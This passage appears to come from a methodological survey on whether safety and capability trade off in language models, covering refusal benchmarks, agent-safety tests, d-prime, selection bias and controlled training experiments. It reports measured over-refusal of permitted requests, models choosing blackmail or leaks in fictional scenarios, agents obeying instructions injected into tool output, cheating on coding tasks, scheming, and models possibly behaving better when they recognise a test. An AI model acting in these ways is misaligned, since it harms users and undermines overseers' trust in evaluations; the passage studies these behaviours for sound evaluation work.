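Refusal suits these methods well because testers can write harmful and harmless requests about the same subject. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) provides 500 such pairs on subjects including weapons, terrorism and fraud. One adversarial prompt asks for a retelling of a famous 1950 robbery that details how the thieves defeat modern security systems. Its harmless counterpart asks for an account of the original robbery.

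Each adversarial prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the model's answer contains specific harmful content. Three AI judges vote on each question, and the share of "yes" verdicts, averaged over all the prompts, is the model's risk score. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model declines, and lower is better for both scores.

Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds private prompts to the published ones, has both scores for 26 models released in 2024 and 2025. Eight are on the frontier:

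| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 18.06 | 5.24 |
| o1 | 19.38 | 5.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.37 | 5.04 |
| Claude Opus 4, with thinking | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.18 | 1.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

If the two scores were unrelated, a panel of 26 would have 3.9 models on the frontier on average, and eight or more only about 1.3% of the time. But Claude Sonnet 4 is on the frontier only because its over-refusal score is 0.01 points lower than o1's. Without it, the frontier would have seven models, and chance would produce seven or more about 5% of the time. The rank correlation of -0.78 across all 26 models is stronger evidence that the two scores conflict, and it shows that the conflict isn't confined to the best models.

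The frontier is more useful for identifying models that could clearly do better. Claude 3.5 Haiku does worse than nine other models on both risk (30.41) and over-refusal (13.16), so a trade-off between the two scores doesn't explain its results.

Small differences in over-refusal deserve little weight. When the terrorism and political violence prompts were re-run on GPT-4.1 mini for Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmark code, the risk score was 58.5, close to the published 59.4. The over-refusal score was 2.3 instead of 0.76, which corresponds to three refusals instead of one among the 132 harmless prompts in that group.

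### A stricter cut-off or better discrimination

A test of harmful requests alone can't show whether a developer has lowered a model's cut-off for suspicious requests or made it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to three versions of a model:

| Version of the model | Harmful, refused | Harmful, answered | Harmless, refused | Harmless, answered |
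|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84 | 16 | 16 | 84 |
| Stricter cut-off | 93 | 7 | 31 | 69 |
| Better discrimination | 93 | 7 | 7 | 93 |

Both changes raise refusals of harmful requests from 84 to 93. The stricter model also refuses 15 more harmless requests than before, while the more discerning one refuses nine fewer.

Psychologists separate the two with a measure called *d*′ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(\text{share of harmful requests refused}) - z(\text{share of harmless requests refused})$$

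Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The original and stricter versions both have a *d*′ of 2, because moving the cut-off changes both terms by the same amount. The version with better discrimination has a *d*′ of 3. The measure assumes that the suspicion scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves with the same spread, which may not be true of a real model.

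Successive Claude models on the FORTRESS leaderboard seem to show both kinds of change. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, over-refusal fell from 21.07 to 4.45 while the risk score rose from 12.96 to 38.01, as one would expect from a looser cut-off. Claude Opus 4 with thinking then scored lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both measures, at 24.76 for risk and 1.89 for over-refusal. A shift in the cut-off alone can't lower both scores. Better discrimination could, but so could answering a dangerous request without the dangerous details, which lowers the risk score without a refusal.

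### The strictest models in biology

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models on biology requests written by fifteen experts. A model should refuse 398 of these requests from the general public, such as how to obtain live dangerous pathogens, and answer the other 144. The 144 cover 24 themes, ten of which are deliberately close to what a model should refuse, including basic questions about virology and bioweapons. Each model got every request ten times.

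These results come from the original runs:

| Model | Dangerous requests refused | Permitted requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 86.3% to 89.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95.3% to 97.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 77.3% | About 98% or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | Close to 100% |

(For some models, Marshall and colleagues give only the range that a group of models fell into.)

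Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the permitted requests, including both models that refused few of the dangerous ones and models that refused more than 70%. The conflict appears only among the strictest models. Marshall and colleagues call it a "bounded tradeoff" and point out that most of these models still answered over 85% of permitted requests. The requests they wrongly refused were mostly close to the boundary between permitted and dangerous, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's over-refusal rate of 24% on this test doesn't mean that it refuses a quarter of ordinary biology questions.

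Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 both have a *d*′ of about 2.5, so they seem to differ only by a slightly different cut-off. Claude Opus 4.8 has a *d*′ between 2.7 and 2.9. It refused 1.5 percentage points fewer dangerous requests than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but answered at least ten points more of the permitted ones, which suggests that much of Claude Sonnet 4.6's over-refusal was avoidable.

A developer could also raise a model's refusal rate on dangerous requests without a stricter cut-off, by teaching it to recognise one particular danger. Requests on that theme made up 42% to 45% of the dangerous requests that the four strictest models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every request on it.

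Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro again in July 2026, a few weeks after the first run. It refused 73.5% of dangerous requests, up from 45.5%, while the share of permitted requests it answered changed by at most about two percentage points. They take this as evidence that safety can improve without a loss of usefulness. But the limit on doing well at both didn't necessarily move, because Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning had already refused 77.3% of dangerous requests while answering nearly all the permitted ones.

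The result also doesn't show that Gemini became better at telling permitted requests from dangerous ones. If it had originally answered 99.9% of permitted requests, a stricter cut-off alone could have produced the same rise in refusals while lowering that figure only to about 99.1%. The permitted requests were also generally shorter and more conceptual than the dangerous ones, so they may have been easier to distinguish from dangerous requests than real researchers' requests would be. To measure how much stricter refusal reduces the helpfulness of a model like this, an evaluator needs harmless requests hard enough that the model wrongly refuses some of them before the change.

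## Checking whether an apparent trade-off is an artefact

A pattern that looks like a trade-off can come from the choice of models, tests or statistics. The 2026 audit *Safety, or Just Capability?* found an apparent conflict between two safety tests in its own data, but the conflict disappeared as more models were added.

They wanted to know whether a developer choosing a model to run as an agent could use one safety benchmark in place of another. They tested up to 22 models, released in 2024 and 2025 by nine developers, on four benchmarks:

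- R-Judge shows a model records of what agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in the output of its tools.
- AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks that take several steps.
- AgentDojo also tests resistance to hidden instructions, but only five models have results on it.

Eighteen models had usable scores on the first three.

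### A trade-off among seven models

Across 18 models, AgentHarm safety had a rank correlation of +0.02 with R-Judge specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless. With only the first seven models, the correlation was -0.64. That apparent trade-off was easy to explain, because a cautious model might refuse harmful tasks and also see danger where there is none.

Seven models are very weak evidence. When two traits are unrelated, the standard error of a rank correlation across *n* models is

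$$SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. With seven, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. The researchers also drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, and a quarter of these groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. Two unrelated traits would produce about the same proportion.

The larger panel doesn't rule out a moderate trade-off between the two traits. A rough 95% interval for their correlation runs from -0.45 to +0.48 for the 18 models, compared with -0.94 to +0.22 for the seven. The 18-model estimate also depends heavily on two developers. Recalculating it from the published scores gives -0.22 without OpenAI's six models and +0.39 without Meta's three.

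*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) recommended comparing benchmarks on at least ten randomly chosen models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) followed this advice with 15 models, which give a correlation a standard error of about 0.27. That is precise enough to distinguish strong agreement from none, but a real trade-off may produce a weaker correlation. With the 18 models in the audit, the true correlation had to be at least about 0.62 in size for an 80% chance of detecting it.

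Safety tests also disagreed in a separate panel of 12 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ranked these models on four benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. They got 0.10. For *m* rankings, the average correlation between pairs is

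$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

or -0.20 here. That looks like a general conflict between safety tests, but four unrelated rankings would agree this little about 6% of the time. The result is good evidence against treating the tests as interchangeable and much weaker evidence of a trade-off.

### What a constant answer would score

R-Judge has 571 records, of which 301 are unsafe. Its official score, F1, combines precision *P* (the share of records called unsafe that really are) with recall *R* (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

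$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a program answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1, and its precision is *q*, the share of records that are unsafe. With *q* at 0.527,

$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q} = 0.690$$

This beats five of the 21 models with valid R-Judge results. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

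F1 can also make very different models look the same. OpenAI's o3-mini cleared 97% of the harmless records but caught just over half of the unsafe ones. Llama-3.1-8B caught nearly all the unsafe records but cleared only 4% of the harmless ones. Both have an F1 of about 0.7. Balanced accuracy, the average of specificity and recall, is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B, while a program that always gives the same answer gets 0.5. Specificity alone has the opposite weakness to F1, because a program that always answers "harmless" gets a perfect score.

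The researchers recalculated their results with all four metrics. These are the rank correlations with AgentHarm safety, with a multiple-choice knowledge exam called MMLU, and with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios:

| R-Judge metric | AgentHarm safety | MMLU | Avoiding blackmail and leaks, capability held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.02 | +0.16 | +0.41 |
| Recall | -0.05 | +0.40 | -0.46 |
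| Balanced accuracy | -0.09 | +0.71 | +0.19 |
| F1 | -0.29 | +0.76 | -0.29 |

No metric reproduces the correlation of -0.64. In the last column, models with higher specificity when judging other agents seem to behave better themselves, while models with higher recall seem to behave worse, even though both metrics are calculated from the same answers. Neither correlation is statistically significant. The signs probably differ because the models have different cut-offs for calling a record unsafe, and a model that calls more records unsafe gains recall and loses specificity.

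An evaluator should repeat the analysis with every reasonable metric and, before computing any correlations, calculate what a model would score by always giving the same answer. The evaluator should also try changing the answer format, since a shared format alone can make scores on different tests correlate.

### Failures that count as safety

AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails gets credit for safety. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models (0.89) but the second-lowest score on a hard science exam, so its safety score is probably due in part to incompetence. Without this model, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity rises from +0.02 to about +0.20.

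InjecAgent instead excludes invalid outputs from the score. Llama-3.1-8B gave valid output in only 116 of 300 cases and resisted the attack in 32% of those. Its score would be 74% if every invalid output counted as safe and 12% if every one counted as a successful attack. More capable models tended to give more valid outputs, so either choice could change the measured relationship between safety and capability. The researchers reported results under all three rules, and their conclusions didn't change.

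Li and colleagues found that 24 of 40 safety benchmarks for agents measure safety but not useful work, which makes it hard to tell a safe agent from an incapable one. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with "capability twins". It pairs each of 212 risky coding-agent tasks, such as installing a software package that secretly sends passwords to an attacker, with a harmless task that requires similar work. A risky task counts towards an agent's safety score only if the agent can complete the twin, and programs check for harm by inspecting files, records and servers. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, completed 92.0% of the twins and still caused harm on 20.9% of the risky tasks that counted.

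Twins can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example with 100 tasks:

| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Twins completed | 90 | 30 |
| Tasks with harm, all among those 90 or 30 | 18 | 9 |
| Harm rate over all 100 tasks | 18% | 9% |
| Harm rate over tasks that count | 20% | 30% |

The weak agent looks twice as safe over all the tasks, but the strong agent is safer when we count only tasks within each agent's ability. This comparison isn't perfect either, because the weak agent's 30 tasks are probably the easier ones. The evaluator can address that by comparing the agents only on tasks whose twins both agents completed.

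A test can also be too easy to distinguish between the models. In the audit, 11 of 22 models refused every request under one jailbreak template, so any correlation with that test depended mostly on the other 11. Averaging the results from three templates left no model with a perfect score, and the test's correlation with AgentHarm safety, with capability held fixed, rose from +0.50 to +0.72. Saturated tests usually weaken correlations, so they are more likely to hide a trade-off than to create one. Before correlating scores, the evaluator should count how many models have the highest or lowest possible score on each test, and switch to a harder or easier version if many do.

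### Models that had to be good at something

Choosing models by their overall quality can create a trade-off from nothing. Suppose capability *C* and safety *S* are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, and that only models above the median on *C* + *S* enter the panel. To find the resulting correlation, replace the two traits with their sum and difference:

$$U = \frac{C+S}{\sqrt2}, \qquad D = \frac{C-S}{\sqrt2}$$

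*U* and *D* are also independent with a variance of 1. Keeping the upper half of *U* doesn't affect *D*, but it reduces the variance of *U* to 1 - 2/π, or 0.363. The correlation between the original traits becomes

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(U)-\operatorname{Var}(D)}{\operatorname{Var}(U)+\operatorname{Var}(D)} = \frac{0.363-1}{0.363+1} = -0.47$$

The stricter the selection, the stronger the false trade-off:

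| Models kept, by *C* + *S* | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| Top 75% | -0.30 |
| Top 50% | -0.47 |
| Top 25% | -0.61 |
| Top 10% | -0.71 |

Selection can also hide a real positive relationship. If the two traits had a correlation of +0.47 among all models, it would be zero among the top half.

Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) covers it in a test of whether language models recognise statistical mistakes. The same problem arises from including a common effect in a network, except that here the common effect is a model's inclusion in the panel.

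Developers probably make this kind of selection when they decide what to release. They are unlikely to release a version that is neither capable nor safe, but they may release one that is outstanding in one respect despite a weakness in the other. Leaderboards can add another round of selection. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites evidence that Meta privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on a leaderboard and released the best one. If a leaderboard's rating rises with both capability and safety, an evaluator who studies its top 20 models is selecting on something close to the sum of the two traits.

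Choosing models by capability alone is less harmful because it doesn't create a correlation between independent traits, though it does weaken one that already exists. For example, a correlation of +0.60 among all models would fall to about +0.41 among the more capable half. Perlitz and colleagues found the same tendency in real benchmarks, whose results agreed less for models of similar rank than for models chosen at random.

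An apparent trade-off can be an artefact even in a large panel of models. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found a correlation of -0.635 between MATH, a mathematics test, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, across 188 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard of open models. The 95% interval ran from -0.714 to -0.540, so chance was a very unlikely explanation. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, however, the correlation was about +0.5.

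The 188 models were those with published scores for every subtask, and well-known models were over-represented among them. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to differences in model size. But size can't be the whole explanation, because with size held fixed the correlation was still -0.625 in the smaller set and +0.32 in the full one. They suggest that other kinds of selection or differences in training also matter. A confidence interval accounts for the limited number of models tested but not for how unrepresentative they are.

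The best check is to choose models by a rule that doesn't use their scores, include weak and unpopular ones, and see whether the correlation persists in the widest set available. Outside evaluators usually can't test the versions that a company decided not to release, but they can calculate how much selection would be needed to explain their result. For example, if dropping the worst quarter of models would be enough to produce a correlation of -0.30, then finding a correlation of that size is no reason for concern.

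### Repeating the test on new models

In the audit, the researchers measured capability by averaging each model's standardised scores on MMLU and the science exam GPQA. More capable models tended to do better on 40 retail tasks involving a simulated user (correlation +0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks over 100 decisions in fictional scenarios (-0.44). Mistral-Large chose to blackmail someone or leak information in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini did so in 1%.

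Capability clearly had a different relationship with each of the two outcomes. Across the 20 models with both results, the correlations differed by 1.00 (95% interval 0.49 to 1.48). It was less clear that capability went with worse behaviour, because the interval for that correlation of -0.44 ran from -0.85 to +0.09, which includes zero.

The researchers then added 19 models in two stages:

| Models | Number | Correlation of capability with avoiding blackmail and leaks |
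|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 21 | -0.44 |
| First addition | 6 | +0.54 |
| Second addition | 13 | +0.01 |
| All new models | 19 | +0.07 |
| Original and new models | 40 | -0.16 |

The data don't show that newer models have overcome a trade-off. The estimated change in the correlation from 21 models to 40 was +0.27, with a 95% interval from -0.25 to +0.78, so the relationship may not have changed. The new mix of developers doesn't explain the difference, because groups of 21 models with the original mix had a median correlation of -0.17.

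The figure for all 40 models is not an independent repeat, because it includes the 21 that suggested the trade-off. The 19 new models are a fairer test, and they show no sign of a trade-off, though 19 models are too few to rule one out. Before the second stage, the researchers predicted that the correlation for the enlarged panel would be between -0.20 and +0.25, with an interval that excluded -0.44. The estimate fell in that range, but the interval included -0.44. Recording both parts of the prediction beforehand made it harder to present the result as a complete success.

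### Counting developers as well as models

Within single developers, the correlations between capability and safety point in both directions:

| Developer | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | -0.40 | -1.00 | 4 |
| Qwen | +0.80 | -0.90 | 5 |
| Google | -0.40 | -0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | -0.40 | -0.40 | 4 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
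| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| Weighted average | +0.26 | -0.14 | |

Mistral's -1.00 comes from only four models, which would fall into a perfect order, in either direction, one time in 12 by chance. The table is more useful for checking for Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship reverses or disappears within groups. If a trade-off affected every developer in the same way, nearly every row should be negative. For blackmail and leaks, four of the six rows are negative, but the two positive rows, OpenAI and Anthropic, contain 13 of the 30 models. For jailbreaks, the rows split evenly. With so few models from each developer, these results can't establish or rule out a common trade-off.

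Models from the same developer also shouldn't count as independent evidence. Among models with similar capability scores, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half in resisting jailbreaks. If one developer's models are all cautious and weak at mathematics, six of them provide little more evidence of a trade-off than one does.

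*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the usual correction for test prompts written from the same template, and it works for models from the same developer too. The correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* - 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number in each group and *ρ* measures how alike they are. For a correlation between two traits, *ρ* is roughly the product of the two traits' own similarities within developers:

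$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,\rho_C\,\rho_S}$$

If a sample has 24 models, four from each of six developers, and models from the same developer have a similarity of 0.7 on both traits, the sample is equivalent to about ten independent models (24/2.47). The correlation needed for significance then rises from about ±0.40 to about ±0.63.

When bootstrapping, the evaluator can resample whole developers instead of single models. Removing each developer in turn, as the audit's researchers did, also helps show whether the result depends on one of them.

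Even models from different developers aren't fully independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* notes that models from different leading companies choose the same wrong answers more often than their individual error patterns would predict, perhaps partly because they share training data. An interval based on resampling developers may therefore still be too narrow.

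### Searching through many pairs

The most negative of many correlations can look like a strong trade-off even when chance alone produced it. With ten unrelated traits measured across 18 models, the most negative of the 45 correlations would typically be about -0.5.

To check whether an apparent trade-off arose by chance, the evaluator can shuffle each test's scores among the models separately, record the most negative correlation, and repeat this thousands of times. The correlation in the real data should be more negative than nearly all of these. Each repeat has to search every metric, subset of models and control variable that the evaluator tried, since each one is another chance to find a negative correlation by luck. Subtracting each model's average score before the search would make false trade-offs more likely, because it forces some correlations to be negative.

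### A correlation that mostly held up

The strongest relationship in *Safety, or Just Capability?* was positive. With capability held fixed, AgentHarm safety had a correlation of +0.72 with resisting jailbreaks across 19 models. The researchers ran many of the checks on it that a suspected trade-off should also face:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Resample whole developers | 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97 |
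| Remove one model at a time | Little change |
| Score refusals instead of task completion | +0.67 |
| Use a different judge for the jailbreak answers | Little change |
| Try every possible score for two models with missing results | Between +0.46 and +0.78, but some choices give a developer interval that includes zero |
| Count the comparisons | Significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons (*p* = 0.0005) |
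| Repeat on new models | Not done, because the new models didn't take AgentHarm |
| Include unreleased models | Not done |

Scoring refusals is especially informative because an agent that tries to do harm and fails gets no credit for refusing. The correlation hardly changed with this scoring, so incompetence can't explain most of it. However, the researchers planned later tests after seeing earlier results, so the correction for nine comparisons doesn't cover everything, and they don't claim to have confirmed the relationship.

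The finding is also unsurprising, since both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests. A trade-off between two different traits would be more surprising, so it should have to pass at least as many checks, including the two that nobody has run here.

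## Changing one model and measuring every trait before and after

These checks can rule out many false trade-offs, but a panel never includes a second, differently trained version of each model. An experimenter can create that comparison by training two copies of one model with the same amount of data and computing, changing one thing in the second copy's training, and measuring both on every trait. Because the budgets are equal, a difference in budget can't hide a trade-off. An experiment can also distinguish between explanations that predict identical correlations, as with the five traits that may or may not share a fixed total.

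### Designing the experiment

The first copy is the control. Almost any further training changes a model, so comparing the second copy with the original would mix the effect of the change being tested with the effect of the extra training.

The experimenter also has to choose whether to add safety data to the ordinary training data or replace some of the ordinary data with it. If the safety data is added, the other traits get as much training as before, so any loss means that the safety data interferes with them. If it replaces ordinary data, the result also includes the effect of losing that training. A developer with a fixed budget needs to know the result with replacement.

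It helps to train several copies of the model with different amounts of the change, such as 1%, 5% and 20% safety data. A capability loss that grows steadily with the amount is unlikely to be chance, and the copies with less safety data may show that some of the safety gain is possible without any loss of capability.

Each version also needs several random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the training data. If repeated runs of the same training give scores with a standard deviation of *σ*, and there are *n* runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

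$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If *σ* is 2 points, three runs of each version give a standard error of 1.6 points, and the true difference has to be about 4.6 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. With eight runs of each, a difference of 2.8 points is enough. In practice, both differences have to be somewhat larger, because the experimenter has to estimate *σ* from the same few runs. Adding test questions doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the measurement of one trained model more precise but doesn't show how much another run would differ.

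The tests should use questions that aren't in the training data, and the experimenter should check that the tests detect a change whose effect is already known. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) ran such a check by comparing ordinary models with "abliterated" versions, which have similar abilities but no longer refuse harmful requests. One AI model questioned the target and another graded the conversation. When the questioner and grader were both reasonably capable, the chance that a random run of the ordinary model scored higher than a random run of the altered one was between 0.89 and 1.00.

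Gautam and colleagues also recommend running the test ten times, but a ten-run average is less precise than they suggest. They found that the score for an ordinary model had settled to within about a point by then, but they measured this by comparing smaller groups of runs with the average of the same ten. The average of nine of those runs will always be close to the average of all ten. Single runs were off by 8.3 points on average, which implies a standard error of at least 2.6 points for a ten-run average.

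Another decision to make in advance is when to stop training. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* trained four small models on harmless data and tested them after each of five passes through it. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes, then less common. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training, so an experimenter who stopped after two passes would have reported a loss of safety that disappeared after three more.

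The profile should also check whether the answers make sense, because incoherent answers can lower a model's safety score without being harmful. In the same study, models trained on multiple-choice or yes-no questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter or word. The automated judge rated many of these answers unsafe, although they gave no help.

### An average that hides a loss

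Suppose an experimenter trains an invented model to refuse harmful requests, with a control and two strengths of the change. Higher is better on every test:

| Trait | Original | Control | Weak change | Strong change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 70 | 68 | 80 | 90 |
| Answering harmless requests | 90 | 91 | 86 | 75 |
| Truthfulness | 60 | 62 | 63 | 62 |
| Avoiding misaligned actions | 75 | 73 | 78 | 82 |
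| Average of the four safety traits | 73.75 | 73.5 | 76.75 | 77.25 |
| Mathematics | 50 | 56 | 55 | 54 |

The strong change raises the model's average safety score by 3.75 points over the control, but the share of harmless requests it answers falls by 16 points. The strong change's average is only half a point higher than the weak change's, but the model refuses 10 points more of the harmful requests and answers 11 points fewer of the harmless ones.

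The discrimination measure *d*′ is 1.8 for the control, 1.9 for the weak change and 2.0 for the strong one. The model has become slightly better at telling the two kinds of request apart, but most of the extra refusals come from a stricter cut-off.

In mathematics, the strong version scores 4 points higher than the original model, but the control gained 6 points from ordinary training, so the safety training lowered the score by 2. Without the control, safety training would seem to have helped. If these scores are averages of three runs with a standard deviation of 2, a loss of 2 points could easily be chance, unlike a loss of 16.

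### Training a model on beneficial traits

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues ran an experiment like this at OpenAI, described in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. Their safety data were invented conversations, each designed to test one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, in one of 12 subject areas. In one conversation, a user wants to update the software of 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for an important visitor. A good answer limits the update to a few robots on their chargers and includes a plan for undoing it.

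These conversations replaced 5% of the ordinary training data. The control was trained on ordinary data alone, with the same amount of compute. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the average score was 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the control.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran 53 other evaluations of safety and benefit to users, including tests of deception, cheating on programming tasks and health advice. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of them, and the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, the model did significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three.

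Across 13 OpenAI models, the average rank correlation between 33 safety evaluations was only 0.107, so a panel would have given little reason to expect such a broad improvement. A single change to one model can improve most safety scores even when those scores are only weakly related across models that differ in many ways.

The researchers also measured ability and refusals:

| Measure | Control | Trained on beneficial traits |
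|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| Software engineering tasks | 23.4% | 30.5% |
| Following instructions | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Refusals on safety evaluations | 13.2% | 23.9% |
| Refusals in everyday conversations | 1.5% | 2.7% |

No measure of ability fell. The gains in mathematics and following instructions could be chance, but those in science and software engineering were statistically significant. The error bars reflect variation between test samples, not between repeated training runs, so they show that these two trained models differ but are weaker evidence that the safety data caused the difference. It would be surprising if replacing 5% of the data with conversations about good conduct made a model 7 points better at software engineering. It is more plausible that the change caused no large loss of ability.

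The clearest drawback is that refusals nearly doubled even in everyday conversations. To see whether refusing more explained the gains in safety, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores only on prompts that both models had answered. The new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven of the 20 evaluations measured the trained traits directly, and the average gain on the other 13 was 0.061.

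Leaving out the prompts that the new model had learned to refuse nearly eliminated the gain on two of the tests. Scores changed by +0.002 on a test of scheming (covertly working against the user or developer) and by -0.003 on a test of deception in written reasoning, so refusals may account for most of the improvement there. The comparison is imperfect, because the model's behaviour may have changed most on the excluded prompts.

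The improvement depended on what the researchers rewarded, not just on the subject of the conversations. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven when they rewarded beneficial traits. Another model, trained only on health conversations, did better than the control on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health and significantly worse on one. Its score on impossible programming tasks that tempt a model to cheat rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

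A model might also behave better only because it recognises a test. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real users, which should make them harder to recognise as tests. The new model did better on 14 of these, but its average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 points across all 53. The effect on ordinary users may therefore be smaller than the overall average.

A model that resists bad instructions might also resist good ones, so the researchers tested both. A prompt telling the model to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the control's average score on health evaluations by 0.251 and the new model's by 0.119. A prompt encouraging careful medical advice raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the new model was just as easy to steer towards good advice.

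They also trained models to give bad medical advice and found that the new model kept more of its good behaviour on other subjects. But here they compared it with a model from before reinforcement learning, so they acknowledge that the extra resistance could come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial traits.

### Changing traits with a prompt

An experimenter can also change a model's behaviour without training it. Fitz and colleagues added a personality description to each model's instructions and repeated tests of knowledge, truthfulness, moral judgement and sycophancy. The descriptions used the "Big Five" traits from psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. To make a model low in conscientiousness, for example, the researchers told it to answer as someone "extremely messy", "extremely lazy" and "extremely careless".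 A 300-question personality test confirmed that the way the models described themselves changed as intended.

Because the model itself stays the same, differences in its size, data and training can't explain the results. These are some of the changes, in percentage points, compared with a neutral prompt:

| Personality in the prompt | Model | Safety test | Change in safety score | Change in MMLU |
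|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium agreeableness | Llama 4 Maverick | TruthfulQA | +9.2 | -0.9 |
| Low agreeableness, low conscientiousness, high neuroticism | GPT-4.1 | Everyday morality | -26.4 | Loss of less than 3 |
| Low agreeableness, low conscientiousness, high neuroticism | Llama 3 70B | Everyday morality | -22.0 | Loss of less than 3 |

Prompting three models to show high extraversion lowered their TruthfulQA scores by between 4.6 and 9.4 points, again with little effect on general knowledge. TruthfulQA scores correlated strongly with capability across the panel of models that Ren and colleagues tested, but the prompting results show that the two don't have to change together within a single model.

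Fitz and colleagues present this as a challenge to the argument about safetywashing. It shows that capability isn't the only thing that affects these safety scores. But a prompt can change the scores on a benchmark that still mostly measures capability when evaluators compare different models without the prompt.

Low conscientiousness was the exception. On its own, it lowered safety scores by 20 to 40 points and also substantially lowered MMLU. A model told to be careless may give wrong answers because they fit the role, so this result doesn't establish that safety and ability depend on a common trait. The combination in the table also included low conscientiousness, but it lowered MMLU by less than 3 points. If carelessness itself removed ability, the combination should have lowered MMLU substantially too. Fitz and colleagues warn that small changes in wording can have large effects, and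 they tested only one style of prompt.

They also count lower accuracy on WMDP as one of the drops in safety that low conscientiousness caused, although lower accuracy means the model displayed less hazardous knowledge.

### When theory predicts a loss

The experiments so far don't show whether some trade-off between safety and capability is unavoidable. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses that question mathematically. It considers a developer who starts with a safe model and trains it further on a new task. The developer wants to minimise the model's loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the desired answers.

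In the first strategy, the developer mixes in some safety data and minimises a weighted sum:

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{safety loss}$$

A higher *λ* puts more weight on safety. Chen and colleagues proved that the resulting loss of capability, compared with the best possible performance on the task, is at most

$$\lambda \sum_{x \text{ in both datasets}} \hat{D}(x)\, D_{KL}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

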